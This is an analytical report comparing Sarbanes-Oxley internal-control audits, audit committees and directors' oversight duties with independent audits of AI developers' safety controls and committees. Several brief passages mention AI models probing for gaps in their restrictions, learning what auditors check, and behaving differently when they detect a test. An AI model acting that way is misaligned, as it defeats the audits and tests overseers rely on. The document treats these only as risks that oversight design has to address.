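Section 404(a) of the Act requires a company's management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to report on whether that control is effective, which gives outsiders a conclusion independent of management's.

About half of the companies that publish a management report on internal control are exempt from the auditor's report. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham (2025) cites 6,205 management reports and 3,142 auditors' reports for 2020. The exemptions cover companies whose public float (the value of the shares held by outsiders) is below $75 million, most companies with revenue under $100 million, and "emerging growth companies", which have revenue under $1.235 billion and went public less than about five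 years ago. Congress and the SEC added these exemptions between 2010 and 2020, mainly because the fixed costs are a greater burden for small companies.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much broader exemption. The SEC would require the auditor's opinion only from companies with a public float of at least $2 billion, raising the threshold for the top category from $700 million and abolishing the middle category, which also needs an opinion today. The SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) estimates that about 81% would be exempt in total, though the remaining 19% account for 93.5% of the total public float. The proposal was still not final in early November, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public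 Company Agenda* (2026) expects the SEC to finalize its pending rules in early 2027.

Under the SEC's proposed rule, a company would also need 60 months of public reporting, up from 12, before it had to get an auditor's opinion on its financial controls. A developer that listed its shares in 2027 would therefore not need one until about 2032, even if investors valued it at a trillion dollars. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia have been public for long enough to stay covered. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but objects that the SEC would turn a temporary concession for new companies into the permanent default. He also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to do so. If the rule is adopted, a newly listed developer could be asked to have its safety controls audited but not its financial controls.

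### How the auditor reaches an opinion

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance about whether any material weakness exists on the last day of the financial year. Internal control is ineffective if it has even one material weakness, which is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or detected.

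The auditor must judge internal control by the criteria in the same recognised framework that management uses. Nearly every US company uses the *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, which a committee known as COSO published in 1992 and revised in 2013. COSO's sponsors are five accounting and finance associations, including the AICPA. The framework has five components: the control environment (roughly, integrity and oversight at the top), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Seventeen principles set out what these components require. COSO designed the framework for operations and legal compliance as well as financial reporting, so an AI developer could already use it to organise its safety controls. But it would not help the developer decide which capabilities are too dangerous for a model with internet access.

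Next the auditor works from the top down. In a financial audit, they start with the accounts as a whole, look at company-wide controls such as the board's oversight, and then ask "what could go wrong?" in each important account. They test only the controls that address those risks. For the internet-access rule, the auditor would start from the harm, such as a model attacking somebody else's computers, and work down to the ways it could happen. Staff might have underestimated the model's capability. An engineer might have opened a connection without asking. Or the approved connection might reach further than the approver realised, which a file of correctly dated approvals would not reveal. Auditors don't normally test redundant controls unless the redundancy is itself a control objective. At an AI developer it often would be, because companies expect some safeguards to fail and so rely on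 several.

Auditors often do a walkthrough to understand how a process works in practice. They follow one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question staff along the way. For the internet-access rule, an auditor might pick one model and trace each step, from its capability test to the request, the approval, the opening of the connection and the entry in the network log. The auditor would probably learn more by asking what happens when the approver is on holiday than by reading the policy.

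The auditor then tests the control's design and operation, which includes checking that whoever runs it has the competence and authority to do so properly. The PCAOB ranks the usual methods from weakest to strongest evidence: asking questions, which is never enough alone, watching the control being performed, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. For a software block on internet connections, the strongest test would be to label a harmless test model as above the level and try to connect it without an approval.

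Auditors need more evidence for riskier controls. They generally treat an automated control as less risky than one that depends on a person, as long as the company restricts who can change the software. They also vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. This could be even more useful at an AI developer, where both the staff and the models might learn what auditors look for.

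When tests find an exception, the auditor decides how much it matters. A control can count as effective without working every time. A deficiency's severity depends on how likely an error is to get through and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. This approach carries over well to AI. The developer in the earlier example could not excuse the nine-day lapse in March by saying that the model did nothing wrong in that time. It could cite a compensating control, such as monitoring that would have cut the connection at the first sign of an attack, but only if that monitoring was precise enough to catch a serious problem.

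Some findings count by themselves as indicators of a material weakness. They include fraud of any size by senior managers, a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the board's audit committee. Equivalents in AI safety would include an executive forging a single approval and a developer learning of a serious breach from its victim.

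Finally, the auditor forms an opinion, which must be adverse if a material weakness exists. Auditors cannot call the controls effective "except for" the weakness, as they might in some other attestations. If the company has limited what the auditor could look at, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or resign. OpenAI's right to choose which employees its assessors may speak to would raise this problem straight away. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* (2017), the report goes to the shareholders and the board, and its first section is the opinion.

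The opinion covers the controls at year-end, so a company has time to repair them. If the developer replaced its approval form with a software block in June, and the block had run long enough to test, the auditor would not have to test the old form. This is sensible for financial reporting, because investors mainly want to know whether they can trust the annual accounts, and management can still correct errors from March before publishing them. A safety opinion would have to cover the whole period, because nobody can undo nine days of unapproved internet access afterwards.

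### What 59 clean approvals prove

Auditors usually test a control by checking a sample of the occasions on which people operated it. With twelve models a year, an auditor would check all twelve approvals. But suppose the developer requires a separate approval for each connection, and staff opened 6,000 connections during the year. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds that each was approved in time.

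If the true exception rate were 5%, each randomly chosen connection would have a 95% chance of being in order. The chance of finding 59 in order in a row would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 0.048. So with 59 clean results, the auditor can have 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. One exception among the 59 would raise that upper limit to about 8%.

| Exception rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean samples needed | Chance that a sample of 59 is clean at that rate |
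|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 in 20) | 59 | 4.8% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 | 55% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 94% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 30,000 | 99.4% |

For many financial controls, a 5% limit on the failure rate is good enough. If a clerk fails to match one invoice in 30 to an order, the company may overpay a supplier a little, and somebody will probably notice when reconciling the accounts. In the AI example, a rate just under 5% would mean almost 300 unapproved connections in a year, and one of them might cause a disaster. Even if staff broke the rule 60 times a year, a sample of 59 would more likely than not contain no violations.

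The auditor could avoid sampling by having software compare every approval with the network log. This would cost little for a well-logged rule, and it would show whether any of last year's 6,000 connections lacked an approval. It would be weaker evidence about next year because, if the future resembles the past, 6,000 clean results support only a failure rate below about 1 in 2,000. A developer that needs a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have to wait several years for the evidence, and by then it would have replaced the system.

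Combining controls helps only if they fail separately. If the approval and the monitoring each fail at most once in 20 times, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in 400. But a rushed launch could weaken both at the same time. The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random, and a model that looked for gaps in its restrictions would not cause them at random. Auditors face the same problem with fraud, which they consider controls more likely to miss than honest mistakes. They therefore examine who could override a control and why, because a larger sample does not help much against someone who knows how to stay out of it.

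For rare and severe failures, a sample with no exceptions shows only that people generally follow the procedure. Confidence that the procedure prevents a disaster has to come from its design, from deliberate attempts to break it, and from evidence that a second safeguard would hold if the first failed.

### Independence and inspection

An auditor has to be independent of the client. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and internal auditing. The client's audit committee must approve in advance any service that is still allowed. The partner who leads an audit has to hand it over after five years, and a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Auditors also may not hold shares in a client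 or take a fee that depends on the result.

These rules leave the largest conflict of interest in place, since the company still pays its auditor and can replace it. Congress therefore had the PCAOB check the auditors' work. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors choose some audits, often the riskier ones, and look at whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. In the 2024 inspections, they found that the auditor hadn't done so in about 39% of the audits they reviewed, and in about 20% at the four largest firms. The accounts may still have been correct in those cases, and a sample weighted towards risky audits will have a higher deficiency rate than average. The PCAOB doesn't name the clients in its public reports, so readers of an unqualified opinion can't tell whether it came from one of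 the deficient audits.

The PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its board and approves its budget. According to *The SEC's New SOX Squad* by Intelligize, which sells research tools for company filings, the PCAOB's chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and the SEC has since replaced the whole board. Demetrios Logothetis, who spent four decades at the accounting firm EY, became chair in January 2026. That month the SEC also halved board members' pay and cut the budget of the PCAOB's enforcement unit by 15%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Targets Auditing Bad Actors With New Enforcement Team* (2026). Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026) reported in June that Logothetis intended to revamp the inspections and a new standard on firms' quality control. In August the PCAOB was about to close the office that represents investors, according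 to Cohn.

The SEC, meanwhile, began hiring for its own Sarbanes-Oxley enforcement group in March 2026, and in August it announced a unit to pursue accounting fraud and misconduct by auditors (Parker Poe, *SEC's New Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit*, 2026). Its chief accountant still calls the PCAOB an "essential element" of the system (Foley & Lardner, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026). SEC enforcement staff usually step in after something has gone wrong, whereas PCAOB inspectors can find careless auditing at a company that is still healthy. Inspection is worth more for AI safety, but the PCAOB's experience suggests that an administration could weaken it within a year without changing the law.

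In November the PCAOB split its enforcement division into five units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). The PCAOB oversees the audits of listed companies and of brokers, and has no authority over what an AI developer trains or releases, so the unit does not supervise AI safety.

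### Whether the opinions are worth their cost

The early costs were well above expectations. In a survey Cunningham cites, the first-year cost of Section 404 averaged $7.3 million for larger companies and $1.5 million for smaller ones. The PCAOB's first standard was widely criticized as too prescriptive, and in 2007 the PCAOB replaced it with the risk-based approach that auditors still follow. More recent figures average about $1.6 million and 11,800 hours of work a year.

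Companies probably spend more on building, documenting and testing controls, which they must do for management's report anyway, than on the auditor's opinion. When the SEC exempted low-revenue companies from the auditor's report in 2020, it estimated that each would save about $210,000 a year, roughly half of it in audit fees. An outside opinion might likewise add fairly little to what an AI developer spends on safety controls it has already promised to run.

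Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compares companies with a public float just below $75 million, which could delay compliance, with very similar companies just above that threshold, which could not. This helps separate the law's effects from other changes after Enron. The companies that had to comply reported more conservative profits and made less use of the estimates that let managers make a year look better than it was. But compliance was costly, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. Because companies below the threshold could delay both management's report and the auditor's, the study measures the effect of Section 404 as a whole and does not show how much the auditor's report contributed.

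Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, studied small companies between 2007 and 2014 that published management's report but were exempt from the auditor's. They estimated how many had ineffective controls that management reported as effective. The exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees. However, companies that left hidden weaknesses unrepaired had about $719 million in lower future earnings, and a fall of about $935 million in market value was delayed because investors did not know of the weaknesses. The $935 million is less a loss to society than to investors who bought the shares at too high a price before the fall. Both cost figures depend on an estimate of unreported weaknesses, so I would put some weight on the direction of the result and very little on the exact amounts.

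Other studies have examined whether the reports give timely warning. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that, among companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, only about a third had reported the weaknesses while the errors were happening. According to Cunningham, the Center for Audit Quality found similar results for 2013 to 2022. Before the most serious kind of restatement, between 8% and 26% of control reports, depending on the year, had mentioned an accounting issue that led to it. After the restatement, 50% to 60% reported a material weakness in most years.

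These results show that a clean report does not rule out later trouble, but they come only from companies that restated their accounts. The sample therefore excludes cases in which an auditor found a weakness and the company fixed it before publishing wrong accounts. The studies show that the process misses many weaknesses, but they cannot show how many errors it prevents.

Cunningham, who has served on the boards of listed companies and wants fewer of them to need the auditor's opinion, argues that effective controls are neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate accounts. This is true, and auditors would agree. He also thinks that companies now design controls to be easy to audit, and that documenting controls leaves auditors less time for difficult accounting judgments. He points out that restatements remain common, with 479 in 2024. However, there were 1,788 in 2006, and the number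 of listed companies has fallen by much less. The decline doesn't prove that Section 404 worked, but it makes the 2024 figure weak evidence that Section 404 failed.

His worry about controls built for the auditor applies more strongly to AI. A developer could easily produce a complete file of signed approvals, and an auditor could easily check it. It is harder to document whether the approver understood what the model could do, and both the developer and the auditor would tend to pay less attention to that.

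### A clean opinion before a bank failure

On 24 February 2023, KPMG signed a clean opinion on the accounts and internal control of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company. Regulators closed the bank fourteen days later. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and alarmed depositors withdrew their money.

KPMG's opinion on internal control may still have been right. It concerned whether the bank's controls could produce reliable accounts, and the bank disclosed in a note to those accounts that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value on the balance sheet. An opinion on internal control over financial reporting does not cover whether a bank is managing its interest-rate risk sensibly or whether it will survive. Critics raise a serious objection to the audit, which is that KPMG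 should have questioned whether the bank could hold those bonds to maturity, since an earlier sale would have forced it to recognise the loss.

An auditor of safety governance could face the same problem if one of the approved models caused a disaster two weeks after a correct opinion. Stating the opinion's limits in the report would help careful readers, but it would do little to protect the auditor's reputation right after the disaster.

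### What carries over to AI safety

Most of the audit method would also work for AI developers. An auditor can trace a model through an approval process as easily as an invoice, rank evidence in the same way, and judge a lapse by what it could have caused. The independence rules would need little rewriting, but the timetable would need more. The schedule Brundage and colleagues propose fits AI developers better than one opinion a year. It combines periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

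The lack of agreed criteria is a larger obstacle. When Congress passed the Act, COSO's internal control framework was ten years old and accounting rules were much older. Even so, the first standard for auditing internal control had to be replaced. AI developers have no comparable agreement on which capabilities call for which safeguards, so the first auditors would be testing controls against disputed objectives.

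AI safety governance also has no equivalent of financial materiality. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and adjust it for circumstances. They can also usually put an upper limit on the damage, because a company can't overstate an account by more than the amount it recorded there. One unapproved connection could do nothing or shut down a hospital, and it is hard to tell which from the number of unapproved connections. Standard-setters could partly avoid the problem by naming breaches that count as material however rarely they happen, much as auditors already treat any fraud by senior managers as a warning sign. They would have to choose these breaches carefully, since a long list would make almost every opinion adverse.

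The last difference is that a wrong opinion on safety controls would be harder to detect. Invented revenue tends to be discovered because the cash never arrives, and the company then has to restate its accounts in public. Rice and Weber could test control reports only because they had those restatements to compare them with. A safeguard that would fail against a determined attacker can look sound for years if no such attacker tries it. Public incident reports would help, but they would miss the safeguards that nobody had tried to get around. A supervisor could find some of these weaknesses by having a second team attack a sample of the controls that auditors had passed, and publish how often the attacks succeeded.

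## Audit committees and board committees for AI safety

The Accord's independent board committee has a model in financial reporting. Every company listed in the United States must have an audit committee, a small group of directors who hire the auditor and deal with its findings. The audit committee's legal powers are much stronger than anything in the Accord.

### What an audit committee can do

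Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars US stock exchanges from listing a company unless its audit committee meets certain conditions. Every member must be a director, and none may take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, supervises its work and settles its disagreements with management. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It must also have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously.

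At an AI developer, a committee with these powers could bring in a second evaluator if the head of research disputed the first one's findings. An engineer who saw a model go online without approval could tell a director without going through the product team. After the dismissals at OpenAI, this direct channel may be as important as the second evaluator.

The auditor must tell the committee about the main risks in the audit, errors that management declined to correct, disagreements with management, and any difficulty in getting information. It must report material weaknesses to the committee in writing before it issues its audit report. If the auditor finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and management fails to deal with it, the auditor may have to report to the full board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send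 the SEC its report to the board, even if the auditor resigns. Private plaintiffs cannot sue the auditor over what it says in that report.

The Accord contains no such ladder. An assessor whose finding the committee ignores can publish it, if the contract allows, or resign.

### Judging the body that hires you

An auditor does not certify the audit committee. The PCAOB's draft standard of October 2003 would have required auditors to evaluate the committee's effectiveness, but critics objected that auditors would be judging the people who hire them, set their fees and can replace them. They also doubted that accountants were qualified to grade directors.

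The final version, Auditing Standard No. 2 of March 2004, kept a weaker form of the idea. The auditor assessed the audit committee as part of the company's control environment, including its independence, how well it understood its job, and whether it raised the right questions and pursued them. The standard left any separate evaluation of the committee to the board. It treated ineffective oversight by the committee as a strong indicator of a material weakness.

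Under the shorter rule that has applied since 2007, the auditor considers whether the board or its audit committee understands and exercises its oversight responsibility. Ineffective oversight by the committee still indicates a material weakness, and the auditor must report it to the full board in writing. The auditor does not give a separate opinion on the committee.

This compromise lets an auditor act on a clearly ineffective committee without having to rate every committee each year. The auditor still has a conflict of interest, because the directors it would criticize decide whether to reappoint it. An auditor that thinks they are overseeing the company poorly can often cite another material weakness, such as a shortage of trained accountants, and reach the same adverse opinion without criticizing them. Investors therefore shouldn't infer much about a committee from an auditor's silence.

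### Directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the leading case is *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that included illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings such problems to the board, but that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable.

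Delaware's Supreme Court settled the current test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. (Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* joins the two conditions with "and", which would make it much harder for shareholders to win.) In either case, the directors must have known they were failing in their duty, which is bad faith. A company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

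An outside report can protect directors as well as expose them. The directors in *Stone* won even though their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. Regulators had made the bank commission an outside review from KPMG, and the review showed that the board had approved policies against money laundering and received regular reports about them.

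*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) had the opposite outcome. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people in 2015. The directors pointed to safety manuals, government inspections and occasional outside audits. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the suit proceed because, according to the complaint, no board committee oversaw food safety, the board had no regular schedule for discussing it, and managers did not pass on positive listeria tests. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The parties later settled the suit for $60 million.

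In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the board treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Neither this case nor *Marchand* went to trial, so no court found that the directors had acted in bad faith.

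### Whether ignoring an auditor makes directors liable

In October 2026 Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom Trump had appointed to run the federal personnel office, claimed that directors who ignore an outside auditor's safety finding risk personal liability. He is right about the extreme case. Shareholders usually have the most trouble proving what directors knew, and a written finding addressed to the directors is strong evidence of that.

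Shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect minutes and board papers before they sue. Suppose an assessor told a developer's safety committee that engineers were connecting models to the internet without approval, and the minutes showed no discussion of it. If one of those models then attacked a hospital and the developer had to pay for the damage, the shareholders' suit would have a good chance of reaching trial.

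The directors would also struggle to argue that safety was a side issue. Anthropic, for example, warns in its prospectus that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

But directors may disagree with an auditor. If the committee questioned the assessor, heard from the head of safety and decided that monitoring made the risk tolerable, a court would probably not find bad faith even if the decision proved disastrous. Kupor's claim holds when a board ignores the report, but it is much weaker when the board considers the report and reaches the wrong conclusion.

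Delaware judges are also more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring violations of law than for misjudging business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack, but the shareholders could not show that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law. Shareholders would face the same difficulty if they sued an AI developer's directors over a finding that the company broke its own voluntary policy.

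Courts have not settled how any of this applies to AI. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* notes that no final Delaware decision has applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance. A California suit accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring red flags, but Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that those flags concern copyright and biometric data, so we may learn little from the case about dangerous models.

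Where a company is incorporated matters too. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas courts need not follow *Caremark*. Since 2025 Texas has also let listed companies bar shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from bringing such suits.

Even a successful suit compensates the company and not the people a model has hurt, and insurers often pay most of the bill.

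National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* explains that Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports, if certain conditions are met. A favourable safety opinion would therefore shield the board, while an adverse one would become evidence against it. Some boards would respond by fixing problems faster, but others would commission narrower assessments or ask for bad news by phone rather than in writing. An annual written opinion, with a scope the board cannot shrink, would make it much harder to limit the evidence in these ways.

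### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Of the developers' committees, OpenAI's has the clearest power to delay a release. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own work (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee oversaw major releases and could delay one over unresolved safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025).

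The committee's position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control through its power to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI also signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the memorandum lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This power is valuable because an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its policy would have to pass that model.

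Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. It thinks the most important is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Kolter does not sit on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

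Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried, whose paper on such guardians Fortune (2026) covers, argues that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board that fired Altman in 2023, and that such guardians can harm both investors and the mission. He doesn't expect the directors to do anything drastic soon, and notes that Altman selected the current board.

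The events of 2023 also show that a formal power may have little effect. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman and did so on 17 November. After staff revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, but a committee that halted a lucrative release could face the same pressure.

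Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. The committee can veto a release but does not make the initial decision. A shareholder suit against Kolter would be difficult because he owes his duties to a charity, which has no shareholders. Attorneys general would normally enforce those duties.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and board

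Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The prospectus it filed on 26 October describes how power is divided among a trust, the seven co-founders and the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, has joined the trust.

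The trust fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes through a single special share. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must agree to the appointment, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders will probably control that committee, which would let them block the director the trust needs for a majority.

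NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, though it can replace directors who refuse to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The founders' special votes end only after the number of founders in the entity that holds the share has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days and a 450-day transition has then passed. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

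The board has a separate safety committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan knows how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, but neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee will depend heavily on what staff and evaluators tell it.

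Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, exempts controlled companies from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, whose members must all be independent within a year of listing. Nasdaq has no such rule for a safety committee, so the directors who oversee Anthropic's models need not be as independent as those who oversee its accounts.

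Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the committee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a release, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and the trust must both approve as well, but only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible, because a company in a race will often be tempted by that argument. But management could avoid the requirement by concluding that the model is safe enough regardless of what other companies' models do, so an auditor should look closely at how management reached such conclusions.

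Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the arrangement. Sharma notes that to sue over the trust agreement, they need at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, and must have held them for a year and keep them throughout the case. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would probably be worth around $100 billion. The company, the trustees and the founders' entity can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties outsiders would most want to enforce it against.

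As far as the public announcements show, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their outside evaluators without giving the decision to their safety committees. An audit committee would have made that decision itself.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Internal councils of staff review the safety of Google DeepMind's models, but formal oversight lies with the board of its parent, Alphabet. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems. That committee could take on AI safety, but its charter would need to include it.

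The closest precedent for the Accord's design is a 2019 Federal Trade Commission order on privacy at Meta, then called Facebook. The order required the company to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, whom only a supermajority of the board could remove. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter and must do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers say. The Commission can approve or remove the assessor. The same order applied to AI safety would be considerably stronger than the Accord.

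xAI's risk framework of August 2025 makes particular employees responsible for particular risks and doesn't give a board committee the power to stop a release. Musk signed the Accord, so xAI or SpaceX must now set up an independent committee in a company he controls.

### Gadinis on monitoring

Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's unusual structure can protect its promises but cannot fulfil them. A company that governs itself has to write rules, apply them to real decisions, and monitor how well it did. He thinks Anthropic has led the industry on rules and has clearly explained its main decisions, including holding back its Mythos model, but remains exposed on monitoring. Companies that discover a failure often suppress it, and he cites scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew long before outsiders did.

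He also cites Anthropic's warnings in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

The argument is persuasive, but it combines two problems that need different remedies. In the scandals, someone inside knew the truth, and independent directors, an anonymous complaints channel and an outsider with access to staff all help bring such knowledge out. The warnings in the prospectus describe failures that may be unknown to everyone at the company. No committee can demand a report on something the company's staff have not noticed, so wider monitoring and better tests have to come first. An embedded evaluator could help with both problems, but would not help with the second if the developer hired one only to interview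 staff.

### What an auditor could say about a safety committee

Much of what makes a committee useful leaves records, and an auditor could give an opinion on it if the developer had set written criteria. The table lists some possible criteria.

| Statement about the committee | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|
| No member works for the developer or takes other fees from it | Check payments, shareholdings and business ties |
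| It received every serious incident report within five days | Compare the incident log with the committee's papers |
| It had the test results before each release it reviewed | Compare the dates of papers, meetings and releases |
| Managers fixed each problem by the date it set | Trace every finding, and repeat the test that failed |
| It met the outside assessor without managers present | Read the minutes and ask both sides |

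Sharma suggests further criteria that would suit an auditor. A company should state who can impose a pause and who can override it. If someone does override a pause, the company should name them and give the reasons before the release. He also suggests that the finance chief model the cost of a 90-day delay before each launch. An auditor could easily check for this, and a committee is more likely to delay a launch if it knows the company can afford to.

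The quality of the committee's judgement would be harder for an auditor to assess. In the case of the model that went online nine days before its approval, an auditor could report that the committee learned of the lapse in April, asked for a software block by June, and got one that worked. But no written criteria would settle whether the committee should have taken the model offline in the meantime, because that depends on how dangerous the model was and how much delay was worth accepting. A committee could also receive every paper on time without understanding any of them.

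Someone other than the committee should commission this kind of opinion, for the reason critics gave in 2003. At Anthropic the trust could do it, since the safety committee has no authority over the trustees. At OpenAI the committee sits in the parent body, so the attorneys general would be the natural choice. One of them is already entitled to advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

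## When financial auditors are liable, and which clients they then accept

A company can sue its auditor for careless work because the two have a contract. Lenders and investors who only read the audit opinion have no contract with the auditor, and courts have disagreed for almost a century about when these readers can sue. A judge hearing a suit over a careless opinion on an AI developer's safety governance would probably start from the cases on financial auditors.

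Suppose a bank lends $200 million to the developer in the earlier example after reading an auditor's clean opinion on its safety controls. The auditor carelessly failed to notice that engineers often connected models to the internet without approval. One of those models attacks other companies' computers, the resulting claims bankrupt the developer, and the bank loses the whole loan. American courts apply ordinary negligence law when a professional's mistake physically injures a stranger, but a narrower rule when the stranger loses only money, as a judgment excerpted in *Economic Harm* explains.

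### Why auditors don't answer to every reader

The narrow rule goes back to the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the 1923 balance sheet of Fred Stern, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 numbered copies. It knew Stern would show them to banks and other creditors, but had not been told which ones. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a lender nobody had mentioned to the auditors, relied on one copy and lost its money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

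The fraud was fairly crude. A Stern employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger by hand. A junior auditor saw the new entry, included it in the total and put off checking it. A jury could find that nobody ever checked it. The auditors had tested about 200 invoices, but they did not claim that these included any of the 17 fake ones.

Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, agreed that a jury could call this negligent. But the court rejected Ultramares' negligence claim because the auditors owed a duty of care only to Stern's company. If every reader could sue over an honest blunder, Cardozo wrote, accountants might face "a liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He doubted that the law should recognise a duty that created such extreme hazards. He also thought that, if it did, lawyers who give opinions on bonds and companies that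 insure land titles would face the same liability, and that only a legislature should make such a large change.

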